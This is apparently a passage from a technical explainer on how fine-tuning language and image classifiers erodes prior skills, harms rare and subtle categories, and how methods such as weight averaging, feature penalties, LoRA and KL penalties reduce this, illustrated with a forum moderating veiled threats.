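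Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original classification task. This is probably because instruction data contains many different requests, so a rule that ignores the prompt fits it badly. Martin and Roger had the Qwen3 models write the responses themselves, to avoid teaching them another model's style. This also trained the models on their own earlier way of responding to prompts.

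Shuffling the classification and instruction data together worked poorly because it diluted the classification training. One experiment had 3,000 classification examples with one token each and 200,000 instruction examples with about 4,000 tokens each. A shuffled batch of 64 would contain about one classification example. Since the loss is averaged over all the tokens in the batch, that example's label would have a weight of only about 1/250,000.

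Doing all the classification training first avoids this competition within a batch. At all three model sizes, this order gave about the same classification performance as classification training alone. Another remedy was to keep the data mixed but multiply the loss on classification examples by 125.

None of this shows how often a model trained on 200 messages would stick or overflow. A short training run might leave the model's tendency to follow prompts mostly intact, but a small set from one forum is likely to cover just one question and a narrow range of messages. Martin and Roger tested few tasks, mostly on one family of models. Their results concern classification, with some evidence about reasoning and summaries.

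### When the answer format takes over

Sometimes a model carries the form of the answers it was trained on over to other tasks. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) call this *format specialization* in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5, a Google model with 13 billion weights, on RTE, the sentence-pair dataset mentioned earlier, where every answer is "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions given with one worked example in the prompt. After 500 steps, it did the same in more than 99% of cases when asked to translate English into German.

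The model learned the format before it learned the task. To show this, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels in a copy of the dataset, so that the answers still had the right form but no longer depended on the sentences. They then compared the weight changes computed from the two datasets. These pointed in almost the same direction at the start of training, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 after 400 steps. Every example gives the same evidence about format, so that evidence adds up quickly, while the evidence about meaning varies from one sentence pair to the next.

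One remedy is to store the answer format outside the model. Researchers first freeze the model's weights and train a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input. They then freeze the soft prompt and train the model with it attached. Because the soft prompt already produces the right kind of answer, the model's weights need to change less to learn the format. Users remove the soft prompt for other tasks.

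The table shows scores for tests with one worked example in the prompt, except on RTE, which had none. The scales differ between rows.

| Task | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Soft prompt first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, the training task | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| Another sentence-pair task | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| Trivia questions | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
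| News summaries | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's scores on six of the eight unfamiliar tasks to near zero. The two exceptions had the same answer format as RTE. With the soft prompt, the model kept most of its other skills and did slightly better on RTE. The order of training was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the trivia score was below 1, and putting a worked example in every training input didn't help either. Training the soft prompt before the model is similar to training a classifier's head first.

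These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. mT5 was already poor at most of these tasks and had not been trained to follow instructions, so it was unlikely to learn that "True" and "False" answered only one particular request. Yang and colleagues later saw a similar collapse in Llama-2 classifiers, which produced labels when asked for summaries. But Martin and Roger's Qwen3 models, trained only on single-token labels, could still reason at length, and when summarizing agent transcripts they flagged dangerous actions as suspicious more often than before training. Instruction-trained models may be less prone to format specialization, though the studies also differ in training method and many other ways.

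### Telling a wrong rule from damaged features

A model with damaged features and a model that has learned the wrong rule could both score 98% on random test messages. The forum can learn more from messages on which the stated rule and the violent-word rule disagree, such as 50 veiled threats and 50 harmless messages with violent words. A classifier that follows the violent-word rule will get nearly all of them wrong, which corresponds to −1 on Warstadt and colleagues' scale. To test for sticking, the forum can ask a new question about familiar messages and see whether the answers still follow the old question.

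This shows which rule the model learned, but not whether it still has the features for veiled threats. If fine-tuning had destroyed those features, the model might rely on violent words and make exactly the same mistakes. To tell the two cases apart, the forum would need to compare linear probes on the model before and after fine-tuning, as Mukhoti and colleagues did with CLIP.

The probes must be trained and tested on messages where the rules give different labels. Otherwise a probe can succeed by detecting violent words, just as the classifier did, and its success would not be evidence about threats. Martin and Roger didn't probe for the user's nationality, so it is unknown whether the features for "French" survived in the models that kept relying on harm. The recovery after instruction training suggests they did, but further training can also rebuild lost features.

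An edit that only removes part of the fine-tuning update gives stronger evidence, because it doesn't train the model on the missing answers. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pretrained language model fine-tuned on new facts could no longer recall old ones, but removing a single direction from each weight update brought many of them back. In smaller models trained on invented biographies, recall of some old facts collapsed, then partly returned during further training on new facts alone. The old facts must have stayed in the weights. Individual facts eroded later and more slowly, and subtracting the shared shift restored them less and less.

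## Why rare and subtle categories suffer most

A classifier learns from a labeled set how often each category occurs as well as what belongs in it. This is useful because, on a forum where threats are rare, an ambiguous message is more likely to be a joke. But learning these frequencies also lowers the score of every message in a rare category. Subtle messages are the most likely to be misclassified as a result, because their wording provides only weak evidence of the category.

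### How a model absorbs category frequencies

The odds of a category are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In these terms, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log-odds given the message = evidence from the message + log-odds of the category overall.

Suppose the starting model gives an 82% probability that the message about the lock on the back door is a veiled threat, which is a log-odds of +1.5. Suppose also that nothing in the prompt suggests threats are rare, so the model treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely before it reads the message. The second term is then zero, and the whole +1.5 is evidence. In the forum's labeled set, 4 of 200 messages (2%) are veiled threats, which is a log-odds of ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89. A fine-tuned model that weighs the wording as before but adds this term gives a log-odds of −2.39,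 or a probability of about 8%.

Training adds the term because it lowers the loss. If a model gives veiled threats an average probability of 10% across the training set, but only 2% of the messages have that label, lowering the category's logit by the same small amount on every message reduces the loss until the average probability reaches 2%. Nearly every batch pushes the logit down, so a model can learn this adjustment long before it learns what the four threats have in common.

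A rare category can survive the adjustment if its wording is explicit enough:

| Message | Evidence | Probability if threats are as common as other messages | Probability if 2% are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | +6.0 | 99.8% | 89% |
| Veiled threat | +1.5 | 82% | 8% |

The 8% may be correct. If 2% of messages on the live forum are veiled threats and the model judges the wording well, about one in twelve messages like this one is a threat. Moderators who would rather read twelve messages than miss a threat can flag every message scored above 5%. Problems arise if moderators keep the usual 50% threshold or the share of threats changes. If a feud raised that share to 20%, the correct probability for the same message would be 53%, but the model would still give it 8%.

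Accuracy can hide failures on rare categories. A classifier that never predicts a 2% category is still right 98% of the time, although its macro-F1 is only about 0.5. Recall on the rare category is more informative, but it is very noisy in a small test set. If a classifier catches half of all veiled threats and the test set contains four, it has a 31% chance of catching at least three, which would put its measured recall at 75% or more. With 40 threats in the test set, the chance of measuring recall that high falls to about 0.1%, but if 2% of messages are veiled threats, finding 40 would take a random sample of roughly 2,000.

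### Rare categories in image models

Unequal category frequencies are only part of the problem, and that part is easy to fix. Image researchers often use a *logit-adjusted loss*, which adds the logarithm of each category's share of the training data to its logit during training and omits it at prediction. Because this term accounts for the frequencies, the model's weights don't need to encode them.

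Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, found that adjusting the loss wasn't enough when they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, on photo collections in which some categories are far more common than others. One of them, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 categories with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. The test sets contain every category equally often, so a bias toward common categories lowers overall accuracy. Compared with training only a classifier on CLIP's unchanged features, full fine-tuning with the adjusted loss raised accuracy on common categories and lowered it on rare ones. Overall accuracy also fell slightly, from 73.5% to 72.9% on ImageNet-LT and from 48.5% to 46.4% on Places-LT, a collection of scenes. Shi, Wei and Li (2025) reran the comparison with improved code in *LIFT+* and got similar results. Training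 only the classifier gave 73.6% on ImageNet-LT and 48.4% on Places-LT, while full fine-tuning gave 71.6% and 46.6%.

Their explanation adds a second penalty to the frequency term. For an image of category *j*,

log *p*(*j*) in training = log *p*(*j*) in testing + log(share of *j*) + log *ζ*(*j*) + a constant.

Here *ζ*(*j*) compares how typical the image's features are of category *j* among the training images with how typical they are among new ones. The adjusted loss assumes that *ζ* is 1, meaning that new images of a category look like the training images. Shi and colleagues measured the features and found that this was no longer true of rare categories after full fine-tuning. In those categories, training images and new images lay at different distances from the category's average. According to their proposition, the loss on such a category is then too small, so training raises its score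 too little and predictions lean toward other categories.

The proof is essentially an application of Bayes' rule. It shows what follows if the features of training images and new images drift apart, but not that fine-tuning must cause this drift. The evidence that it does comes from measurements on ImageNet-LT. Estimating *ζ* to correct for it would take many more images of the rare categories, which the developers don't have.

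Training fewer weights reduced the problem. When Shi and colleagues trained an arbitrary 0.1% to 2% of the weights and froze the rest, the model was as accurate as with full fine-tuning on common categories and more accurate on rare ones. Their full method, LIFT+, trains a small added module. It also starts each category's part of the head from CLIP's encoding of the category's name, so the model doesn't have to learn a category from five photos alone. The table compares LIFT+ with two earlier methods that train all of CLIP's roughly 150 million weights. Each cell gives percent accuracy on common (over 100 training images), intermediate (20 to 100), and rare (under 20) categories.

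| Method | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT |
|---|---|---|
| VL-LTR, which also uses outside data | 84.5 / 74.6 / 59.3 | 54.2 / 48.5 / 42.0 |
| BALLAD, which adds a second stage on rebalanced data | 79.1 / 74.5 / 69.8 | 49.3 / 50.2 / 48.4 |
| LIFT+, which trains under 1% as many weights | 79.9 / 76.1 / 71.7 | 50.8 / 52.0 / 51.6 |

VL-LTR has the highest accuracy on common categories and by far the lowest on rare ones. BALLAD trains just as many weights but comes within two to three points of LIFT+ on rare categories, so the number of trained weights can't be the only factor. Rebalancing the data evidently recovers a good deal of the accuracy lost on rare categories.

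Rarity doesn't always make a category hard, either. On iNaturalist, a collection of 8,142 species, LIFT+ scored 80.8% on the rarest species and 73.0% on the most common. Given only their names, CLIP could hardly tell these species apart, so fine-tuning had little skill to erode. On the other two collections, CLIP did well from names alone, and training a classifier on its features raised accuracy on rare categories only slightly. Full fine-tuning may therefore have eroded CLIP's original accuracy on those categories, but the main comparison was with the trained classifier.

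### What balancing the labels changes

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2025), Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi encountered the frequency problem when they used language models to predict whether security experts had rated a cyberattack report as a low, medium or high threat. Of their 1,136 training reports, 774 were rated low, 251 medium and 111 high. Models fine-tuned with LoRA on all of these reports answered "low" in more than 90% of test cases. Always answering "low" would have been right 68% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.27.

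The team then discarded reports at random until each level had 111. This removed 71% of the training data, but the models became much better:

| Model | Macro-F1, prompted | Macro-F1, after balanced fine-tuning | Accuracy, after balanced fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.57 | 70% |
| Command R+ 111B | 0.31 | 0.55 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.52 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.21 | 0.50 | 67% |
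| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.41 | 50% |

In accuracy, the best model beat the constant answer "low" by only two points, although its macro-F1 was twice as high.

The prompted models performed poorly and tended to exaggerate, rating minor incidents as medium or high. Fine-tuning on the unbalanced reports may still have made them worse at catching serious threats, which matters most to a security team. A model that exaggerates raises many false alarms but also catches many of the serious threats, and it must miss many of those once it rates nine incidents out of ten as "low". Wang and colleagues gave no scores for the models trained on unbalanced reports, so the size of any loss is unknown.

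*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (Nowak, Figge and Häussler, 2025), a study of software updates and app reviews, is the closest comparison so far to the forum's situation because it uses capable instruction-following models and small labeled sets, and compares each fine-tuned model with its own prompted version. The researchers sorted update notes into seven types, such as new features, bug fixes and privacy improvements. They fine-tuned models on 100 to 2,000 labeled notes, using either the natural mix of types or equal numbers of each.

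With the natural mix, OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 beat its prompted version with few labels, fell below it with 500, and then rose above it again. Two Mistral models stayed below their prompted versions until they had 2,000 labels. The smaller GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano beat their prompted versions at every training-set size. Balanced sets gave steadier improvement and higher best scores, but Mistral Small still needed 1,000 labels to overtake its prompted version, and Mistral Large needed 2,000. On app reviews, which had nine categories, no fine-tuned model fell below its prompted version at any training-set size.

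The test notes came from the same source as the training notes, so these losses aren't erosion in the strict sense. They are surprising because fine-tuning should do best on familiar data. A forum with 200 labels is in the range where the outcome depended on the model and on luck, and it has very few examples of its rare categories. In a natural mix of 100 update notes, only one or two would concern privacy, compared with about 14 in a balanced set.

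Nowak and colleagues also gave separate F1 scores for every category after training on 2,000 examples in the natural mix. Across both tasks and the five models tested before and after fine-tuning, these scores allow 80 comparisons:

| Size of category in the test set | Improved | Unchanged | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 or more cases | 44 | 0 | 1 |
| 31 or fewer cases | 25 | 1 | 9 |

Small categories got worse about a quarter of the time and large ones almost never, which fits the idea that fine-tuning puts rare categories at risk. But most small categories improved, and some of the losses may be noise, since several of these categories had fewer than 20 test cases. The largest drop was in GPT-4.1 Mini's score for reviews that raise security concerns, which fell from 0.63 to 0.44, and there were only 13 such reviews.

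Much smaller models did far worse on rare categories. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same 2,000 update notes, scored 0.93 on the most common type and zero on both privacy improvements and marketing changes, although its training set had roughly 20 to 30 examples of each. Prompted GPT-4.1 scored 0.44 and 0.40 on those two types.

Balancing also causes a problem, because the model then learns that every category is equally common. Suppose a classifier trained on a balanced set catches 80% of veiled threats and wrongly flags 10% of other messages. If half of all messages were threats, 89% of its flags would be correct. On a forum where 2% are threats, 1,000 messages would produce 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, so only 14% would be correct. The forum's operators can correct for this by subtracting a constant from the category's logit or by raising the threshold.

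The forum has a harder time balancing its data. Discarding messages until the categories are equal would leave only four messages in each. Repeating the four veiled threats many times would balance the frequencies, but the model might memorize them. Repetition would also correct only the frequency term, not the mismatch between training cases and new ones, which Shi and colleagues found hard to correct. Balancing helps most when the forum adds new examples, for instance by searching old reports for threats that moderators have already dealt with.

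### Subtle categories across datasets

Openly abusive messages share words, so a label on one helps the model recognize others. Veiled threats share little wording. One mentions a lock, another a child's school, and a third a long drive home at night. Labeling four of them may therefore teach a model little about the rest, unless it already has the concept. More labels from the same forum may not help much with threats that people phrase differently elsewhere.

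Implicit hate speech, which expresses prejudice without slurs, poses the same difficulty. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. Their main training set consisted of tweets from accounts linked to American extremist groups, with openly hateful tweets removed. They used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of features, and either fine-tuned the whole model or trained only a small classifier on the unchanged features. The table gives macro-F1 for two of the models:

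| Test data | NV-Embed, features unchanged | NV-Embed, fine-tuned | Stella, features unchanged | Stella, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tweets from the training source | 79.8 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Posts from Reddit and Twitter | 72.7 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Texts written to fool a classifier | 65.6 | 72.6 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| Machine-written statements about minorities | 76.6 | 84.8 | 74.6 | 80.2 |

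Fine-tuning helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues found with images. There were exceptions, such as the smallest model, E5, which fell from 62.4 to 58.9 on the texts written to fool a classifier. But the results are good evidence that fine-tuning on a subtle concept doesn't have to distort the features needed to recognize it elsewhere. The training set was large, at about 11,000 tweets, and the team used LoRA for NV-Embed.

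Some of the generalization gaps were large. E5, for example, scored 86.7 on the Reddit and Twitter posts it was trained on but only 58.7 on the extremist tweets. Different definitions of hate probably explain part of this gap. The Reddit and Twitter dataset counts a post as hateful if enough annotators found it offensive, while the extremist tweet dataset counts a tweet as hateful only if the hatred is implicit. None of these scores show that fine-tuning eroded the models' grasp of hate speech, because Cheremetiev and colleagues had no prompted version of the same models to compare with.

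The fine-tuned NV-Embed's errors suggest that it relied partly on topic. It tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and to miss hateful tweets about the American far right. It confidently recognized calls for deportation but missed hateful tweets that require background knowledge, such as familiarity with far-right factions. A classifier that learns to flag tweets for mentioning immigrants is using the same kind of shortcut as one that flags text for containing a violent word.

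### When the label's name is a poor guide

So far, prompted models have had an advantage over fine-tuned ones on rare categories they could already recognize, but not on categories whose names leave the annotators' meaning unclear.

The clearest case comes from the Global Terrorism Database, in which researchers have sorted more than 200,000 incidents into nine attack types. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) compared fine-tuned models with prompted ones on 2,000 incidents from 2017 onward. The fine-tuned models had learned from about 170,000 earlier incidents. The table shows F1 for four attack types. ConfliBERT was pretrained on texts about armed conflict, while Confli-mBERT started from a general-purpose model.

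| Attack type | ConfliBERT, fine-tuned | Confli-mBERT, fine-tuned | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | DeepSeek V3.2, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Hijacking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Hostage-taking in a building | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

"Unknown" is a residual category for incidents that the coders couldn't place. The prompt included an instruction to use it for vague descriptions, but this evidently wasn't enough for the models to reproduce the coders' judgment. Although Meher describes the prompt as having no worked examples, the version in the appendix has five, none labeled "Unknown". About 11% of the labels are "Unknown", so the category isn't rare, and the fine-tuned models had thousands of examples to learn from.

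The other three types are rare, together making up under 2% of the labels, and most people know what a hijacking is. Prompted Gemini beat Confli-mBERT, the general-purpose fine-tuned model, on all three and ConfliBERT on two, but the sample contained only 8 to 12 cases of some of these types, so the exact scores mean little. Confli-mBERT was also weak on the full test set of 37,709 incidents, where it found only 40 of 154 hijackings. Meher had given each of the 613 hijackings in the training set about 136 times the weight of a bombing, so reweighting a rare category doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. ConfliBERT found 98 of the 154, which suggests that what a model learned in pretraining matters most where labels are scarce.

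Judgments of people's character give a less clear result. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, asked annotators how trustworthy, sociable and competent a social media post made its target seem, on a scale of seven levels. Trust and sociability are the two parts of what psychologists call warmth. The team fine-tuned BERTweet, a small model, on about 1,000 of these posts and compared it with several prompted models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

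| Judgment | Accuracy, BERTweet | Accuracy, GPT-5.2 | F1, BERTweet | F1, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Sociability | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Competence | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

BERTweet was more accurate than GPT-5.2 on sociability and competence, but it did not lead in F1 on competence. GPT-5.2 also overtook it in F1 on sociability when the prompt included worked examples. On a three-level scale, the two had nearly the same accuracy on sociability (0.81 and 0.83), but BERTweet's F1 was much lower (0.54 against 0.74). A model would produce this pattern if it had learned the label frequencies and seldom used rare labels, such as neutral on sociability, which applied to only 5% of the posts.

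The annotators' definition of competence also differs most from what a reader might expect. They rated a post that compared Donald Trump to Hitler at −3 for trust but +2 for competence, because it implied that he was capable. They also agreed least on competence. A fine-tuned model may learn such habits from the labels, while a prompted one has only the written definition.

### Testing the explanation on ten tasks

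These cases suggest that prompting should do well when a category matches the ordinary meaning of its name, and that training on labels should do better when annotators have defined the category themselves. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024) proposed much the same distinction in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, after comparing the two methods on ten tasks from the study of literature and culture. They prompted three models, including GPT-4o, with a task description and ten examples, and trained four others on the full set of labels. The table gives the best accuracy for each approach, except for the last task, where the figure is a rank correlation multiplied by 100.

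| Task | Training labels | Best prompted | Best trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify which of 70 types a folktale belongs to | 328 | 84 | 62 |
| Decide whether a text treats a machine as alive | 197 | 87 | 84 |
| Identify a novel's genre | 1,250 | 72 | 74 |
| Recognize stream-of-consciousness prose | 200 | 93 | 95 |
| Identify a character's emotion | 276 | 37 | 40 |
| Tell narrative from non-narrative texts | 4,191 | 88 | 93 |
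| Recognize passages that introduce strange technology | 609 | 76 | 88 |
| Tell haiku from other poems | 368 | 81 | 99 |
| Tell recalled, retold and imagined stories apart | 2,285 | 41 | 68 |
| Estimate how much time passes in a passage | 589 | 49 | 78 |

On the first five tasks, which involve widely known concepts, prompting did better than fine-tuning on labels or came within three points of it. Fine-tuning did clearly better on three tasks whose concepts researchers had largely constructed for their own studies: strange technology, elapsed time, and the difference between recalled, retold and imagined stories. The number of labels doesn't explain the pattern, since there were more labels for genre than for strange technology or elapsed time.

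The folktale result also concerns rare categories. The trained models had 328 training texts for 70 types, an average of fewer than five per type. GPT-4o's prompt described all 70 types, and its pretraining data probably included many of the tales. Bamman and colleagues checked whether it had memorized the test texts and found little evidence that it had.

Haiku and narrative fit this pattern less well, because both have familiar names and the trained models still did better. For narrative, the reason may be how the researchers assigned the labels. They labeled whole genres, so every passage from a biography counted as narrative and every passage from a Supreme Court proceeding as non-narrative, even if it told a story. This rule differs from the familiar meaning of "narrative", but the trained models learned it well enough to apply it to genres missing from their training data.

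For haiku, one fine-tuned model, RoBERTa, scored 99%, while the similar BERT scored 78%, about the same as the prompted models. Such a large gap suggests that the texts contain a clue only RoBERTa could use, perhaps in their formatting. If so, its near-perfect score doesn't show a better grasp of haiku.

The rule therefore holds up reasonably well if it refers to how annotators assigned the labels, not how familiar the name sounds. That makes it harder to apply in advance, because a developer can't tell from a category's name whether the annotators used it in the ordinary way. Bamman and colleagues also proposed the distinction to describe results they already had, so those ten tasks don't independently test it. The conflict data fit it well, as do the unstated conventions that Šuppa and Kopčan blamed for many of their prompted model's shortfalls. The threat levels also fit, because the prompted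 models rated incidents as more serious than the experts did, even though Wang and colleagues' prompt defined all three levels.

All of these studies except those by Nowak and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compare different models, so they help a developer choose a method but don't measure erosion. A single classifier can also need both methods. The forum's moderators may have a rule that insults between friends don't count, which a model can learn from labels, but the starting model probably already recognizes a veiled threat. Fine-tuning on the 200 messages could teach the model the rule but also lower its score for the message about the lock from 82% to 8%.

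## Methods that keep the fine-tuned model close to its starting point

The forum wants the model to learn the new rule about insults between friends without lowering its score for the message about the lock. Many sets of weights fit 200 labels about equally well, and some are much further from the starting model than others. If the starting model was mostly right about the messages nobody labeled, it makes sense to prefer weights that change the model as little as possible. Some methods limit how much the weights change, others limit how much the internal features or the outputs change, and replay keeps general data in the training set.

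### Averaging the old and new weights

The simplest method works after training has finished. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune a model as usual and then mix each weight with its original value:

*θ*(*α*) = (1 − *α*)*θ*₀ + *αθ*₁.

Here *θ*₀ and *θ*₁ are the weights of the starting and fine-tuned models, and *α* is the fraction taken from the fine-tuned model. The method is called WiSE-FT. The repair that restored some of the object detectors' coverage used the same formula with *α* = 0.75.

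If fine-tuning changes only the output layer, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the logits. The table shows this with invented log-odds of harassment for two messages and the resulting probabilities. The starting model wrongly flags a joking insult between friends.

| *α* | Message about the lock | Joking insult between friends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | +1.5 (82%) | +1.0 (73%) |
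| 0.25 | +0.5 (63%) | −0.25 (44%) |
| 0.5 | −0.4 (39%) | −1.5 (18%) |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | −2.4 (8%) | −4.0 (2%) |

With a 50% threshold, the starting model gets the joke wrong and the fine-tuned model misses the threat. Averaging them with any *α* between about 0.2 and 0.39 classifies both correctly, because the fine-tuned model is much more confident about the joke than the starting model. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar pattern in image models. The fine-tuned model was more confident on familiar images and the starting model on unfamiliar ones, so the average tended to follow whichever model was more accurate on that kind of image.

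Their main results are for a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet photos and tested on five other collections, including sketches and sculptures. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five unfamiliar collections |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, given category names | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the two, *α* = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning caused 4.8 points of erosion. Averaging removed all of it and improved accuracy on the trained task. On six other shifts, the averaged model was 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model, and it was at most 0.3 points less accurate on familiar images.

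Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives a model no better than a random one, so it's surprising that averaging a fine-tuned model with its starting model works. But these two share their early training, and Wortsman and colleagues observed that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the two models' weights. This isn't guaranteed, though. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found that an equal mix (*α* = 0.5) was no longer close to the best choice after a different kind of fine-tuning, possibly because the weights had left the region where such averages work.

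Evidence from small training sets is fairly encouraging for WiSE-FT with CLIP. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) found that it was the main exception among many methods for making image models robust that failed when training data was scarce, although even their smallest sets had about 1,000 images. The evidence is worse for language models. Harmon and colleagues merged models from before and after post-training and were surprised that this didn't reduce forgetting.

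### Penalties on changes to weights and features

A penalty limits the change during training. The L2SP method adds the squared distance from the starting weights to the loss:

loss = label loss + *λ*‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖².

L2SP holds a weight back more when the labels constrain it less. Suppose the label loss for a single weight is (*h*/2)(*θ* − *θ*₁)², where a larger *h* means a tighter constraint. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero shows that the weight moves a fraction *h*/(*h* + 2*λ*) of the way from *θ*₀ to *θ*₁. With *λ* = 1, a weight with *h* = 8 moves 80% of the way and a weight with *h* = 0.5 moves 20%. Averaging with *α* = 0.5 would move both halfway.

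*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that L2SP, which pulls weights toward their starting values, was much more effective than ordinary weight decay, which pulls them toward zero. But when Wortsman and colleagues varied *λ*, the strength of L2SP's pull, no setting beat the best averages of the starting and fine-tuned weights.

Distance between weights is also a crude measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. In the two-input model, doubling *v* and halving both *b*₁ and *b*₂ moves every weight but leaves every score the same. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore penalize changes in the features. Their method, LDIFS, uses

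loss = label loss + *λ* × average of ‖*Φ*(*x*) − *Φ*₀(*x*)‖²,

where *Φ*(*x*) and *Φ*₀(*x*) are the features that the current and starting models compute for a training image *x*. The features come from several layers, because preserving only the last layer's features didn't help much.

The table gives accuracy on the trained task in percent, then the average change in probe accuracy on other datasets in percentage points. For all three columns, the team trained the head first.

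| Fine-tuning task | No penalty | L2SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.5 / −8.7 | 96.5 / −2.1 | 97.0 / −0.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.7 / −6.0 | 99.2 / +1.5 | 99.5 / +2.6 |
| German traffic signs | 98.5 / −0.9 | 95.0 / +1.2 | 97.8 / +1.3 |
| Car models | 85.0 / −0.6 | 83.9 / +0.5 | 85.3 / −0.2 |
| ImageNet | 82.1 / −0.9 | 80.8 / −0.1 | 82.2 / +0.4 |

Scores on these tasks fell by less than a point with LDIFS and by up to 3.5 points with L2SP. The LDIFS penalty used only images from the fine-tuning set, yet the features of images from other datasets stayed close to their old values too.

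These benefits apply to the features, which a new probe can read, but neither penalty covers the head. In the two-input model with *v* = *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, training the model to score open abuse at 0.5, as the moderators wanted, also lowered the score for veiled threats to 0.707. If a strong penalty holds *b*₁ at 1, the head has to make the whole correction, so *v* and the score for veiled threats both fall to 0.5. The features are intact, but the classifier that the forum uses is worse than it would be without the penalty. Freezing the head instead would put the correction into *b*₁ and leave veiled threats at 1, although inputs in real models share far more features than these two do.

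### LoRA and the learning rate

LoRA restricts the weight change to a low-rank matrix, *BA*, but doesn't directly limit how large the change is. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. After instruction training on programming, LoRA solved 36% of a set of coding problems at rank 16 and 42% at rank 64, while full fine-tuning reached 50%. But on tests of common sense and science, the rank-64 model scored 51% and the fully fine-tuned model scored 41%.

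With the rank raised to 256, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning in coding and still forgot less. In mathematics, LoRA at that rank learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning but also forgot nearly as much. Biderman and colleagues describe the rank as a setting that trades learning against forgetting.

Later work suggests that the learning rate explains much of LoRA's advantage. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates and saved intermediate versions. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, if full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. They found a similar result for Llama-2-7B on mathematics. When they looked only at the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' finding.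 Most developers choose the learning rate this way, so LoRA may still forget less in ordinary use.

Other comparisons also mostly favor LoRA, with reservations:

- *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but could forget more at high learning rates.
- *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train few weights, and LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings.
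- In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model trained with plain LoRA still lost much of its earlier ability. An added penalty on weight changes saved about four points, at some cost in learning.

A low forgetting score can also mean that a model learned little to begin with. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on a series of classification tasks. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned model still ended with higher average accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

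### Staying close in output

The outputs are what users see, and the usual measure of how far they have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one message it is

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)],

where *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the starting and fine-tuned models' probabilities for answer *y*. If fine-tuning lowers the probability that the message about the lock is a threat from 82% to 70%, the divergence is about 0.04. If the probability falls to 8%, the divergence is about 1.6. A KL penalty adds *β* times the average divergence to the loss. Calculating it takes no labels, so the forum could include thousands of unlabeled messages from elsewhere.

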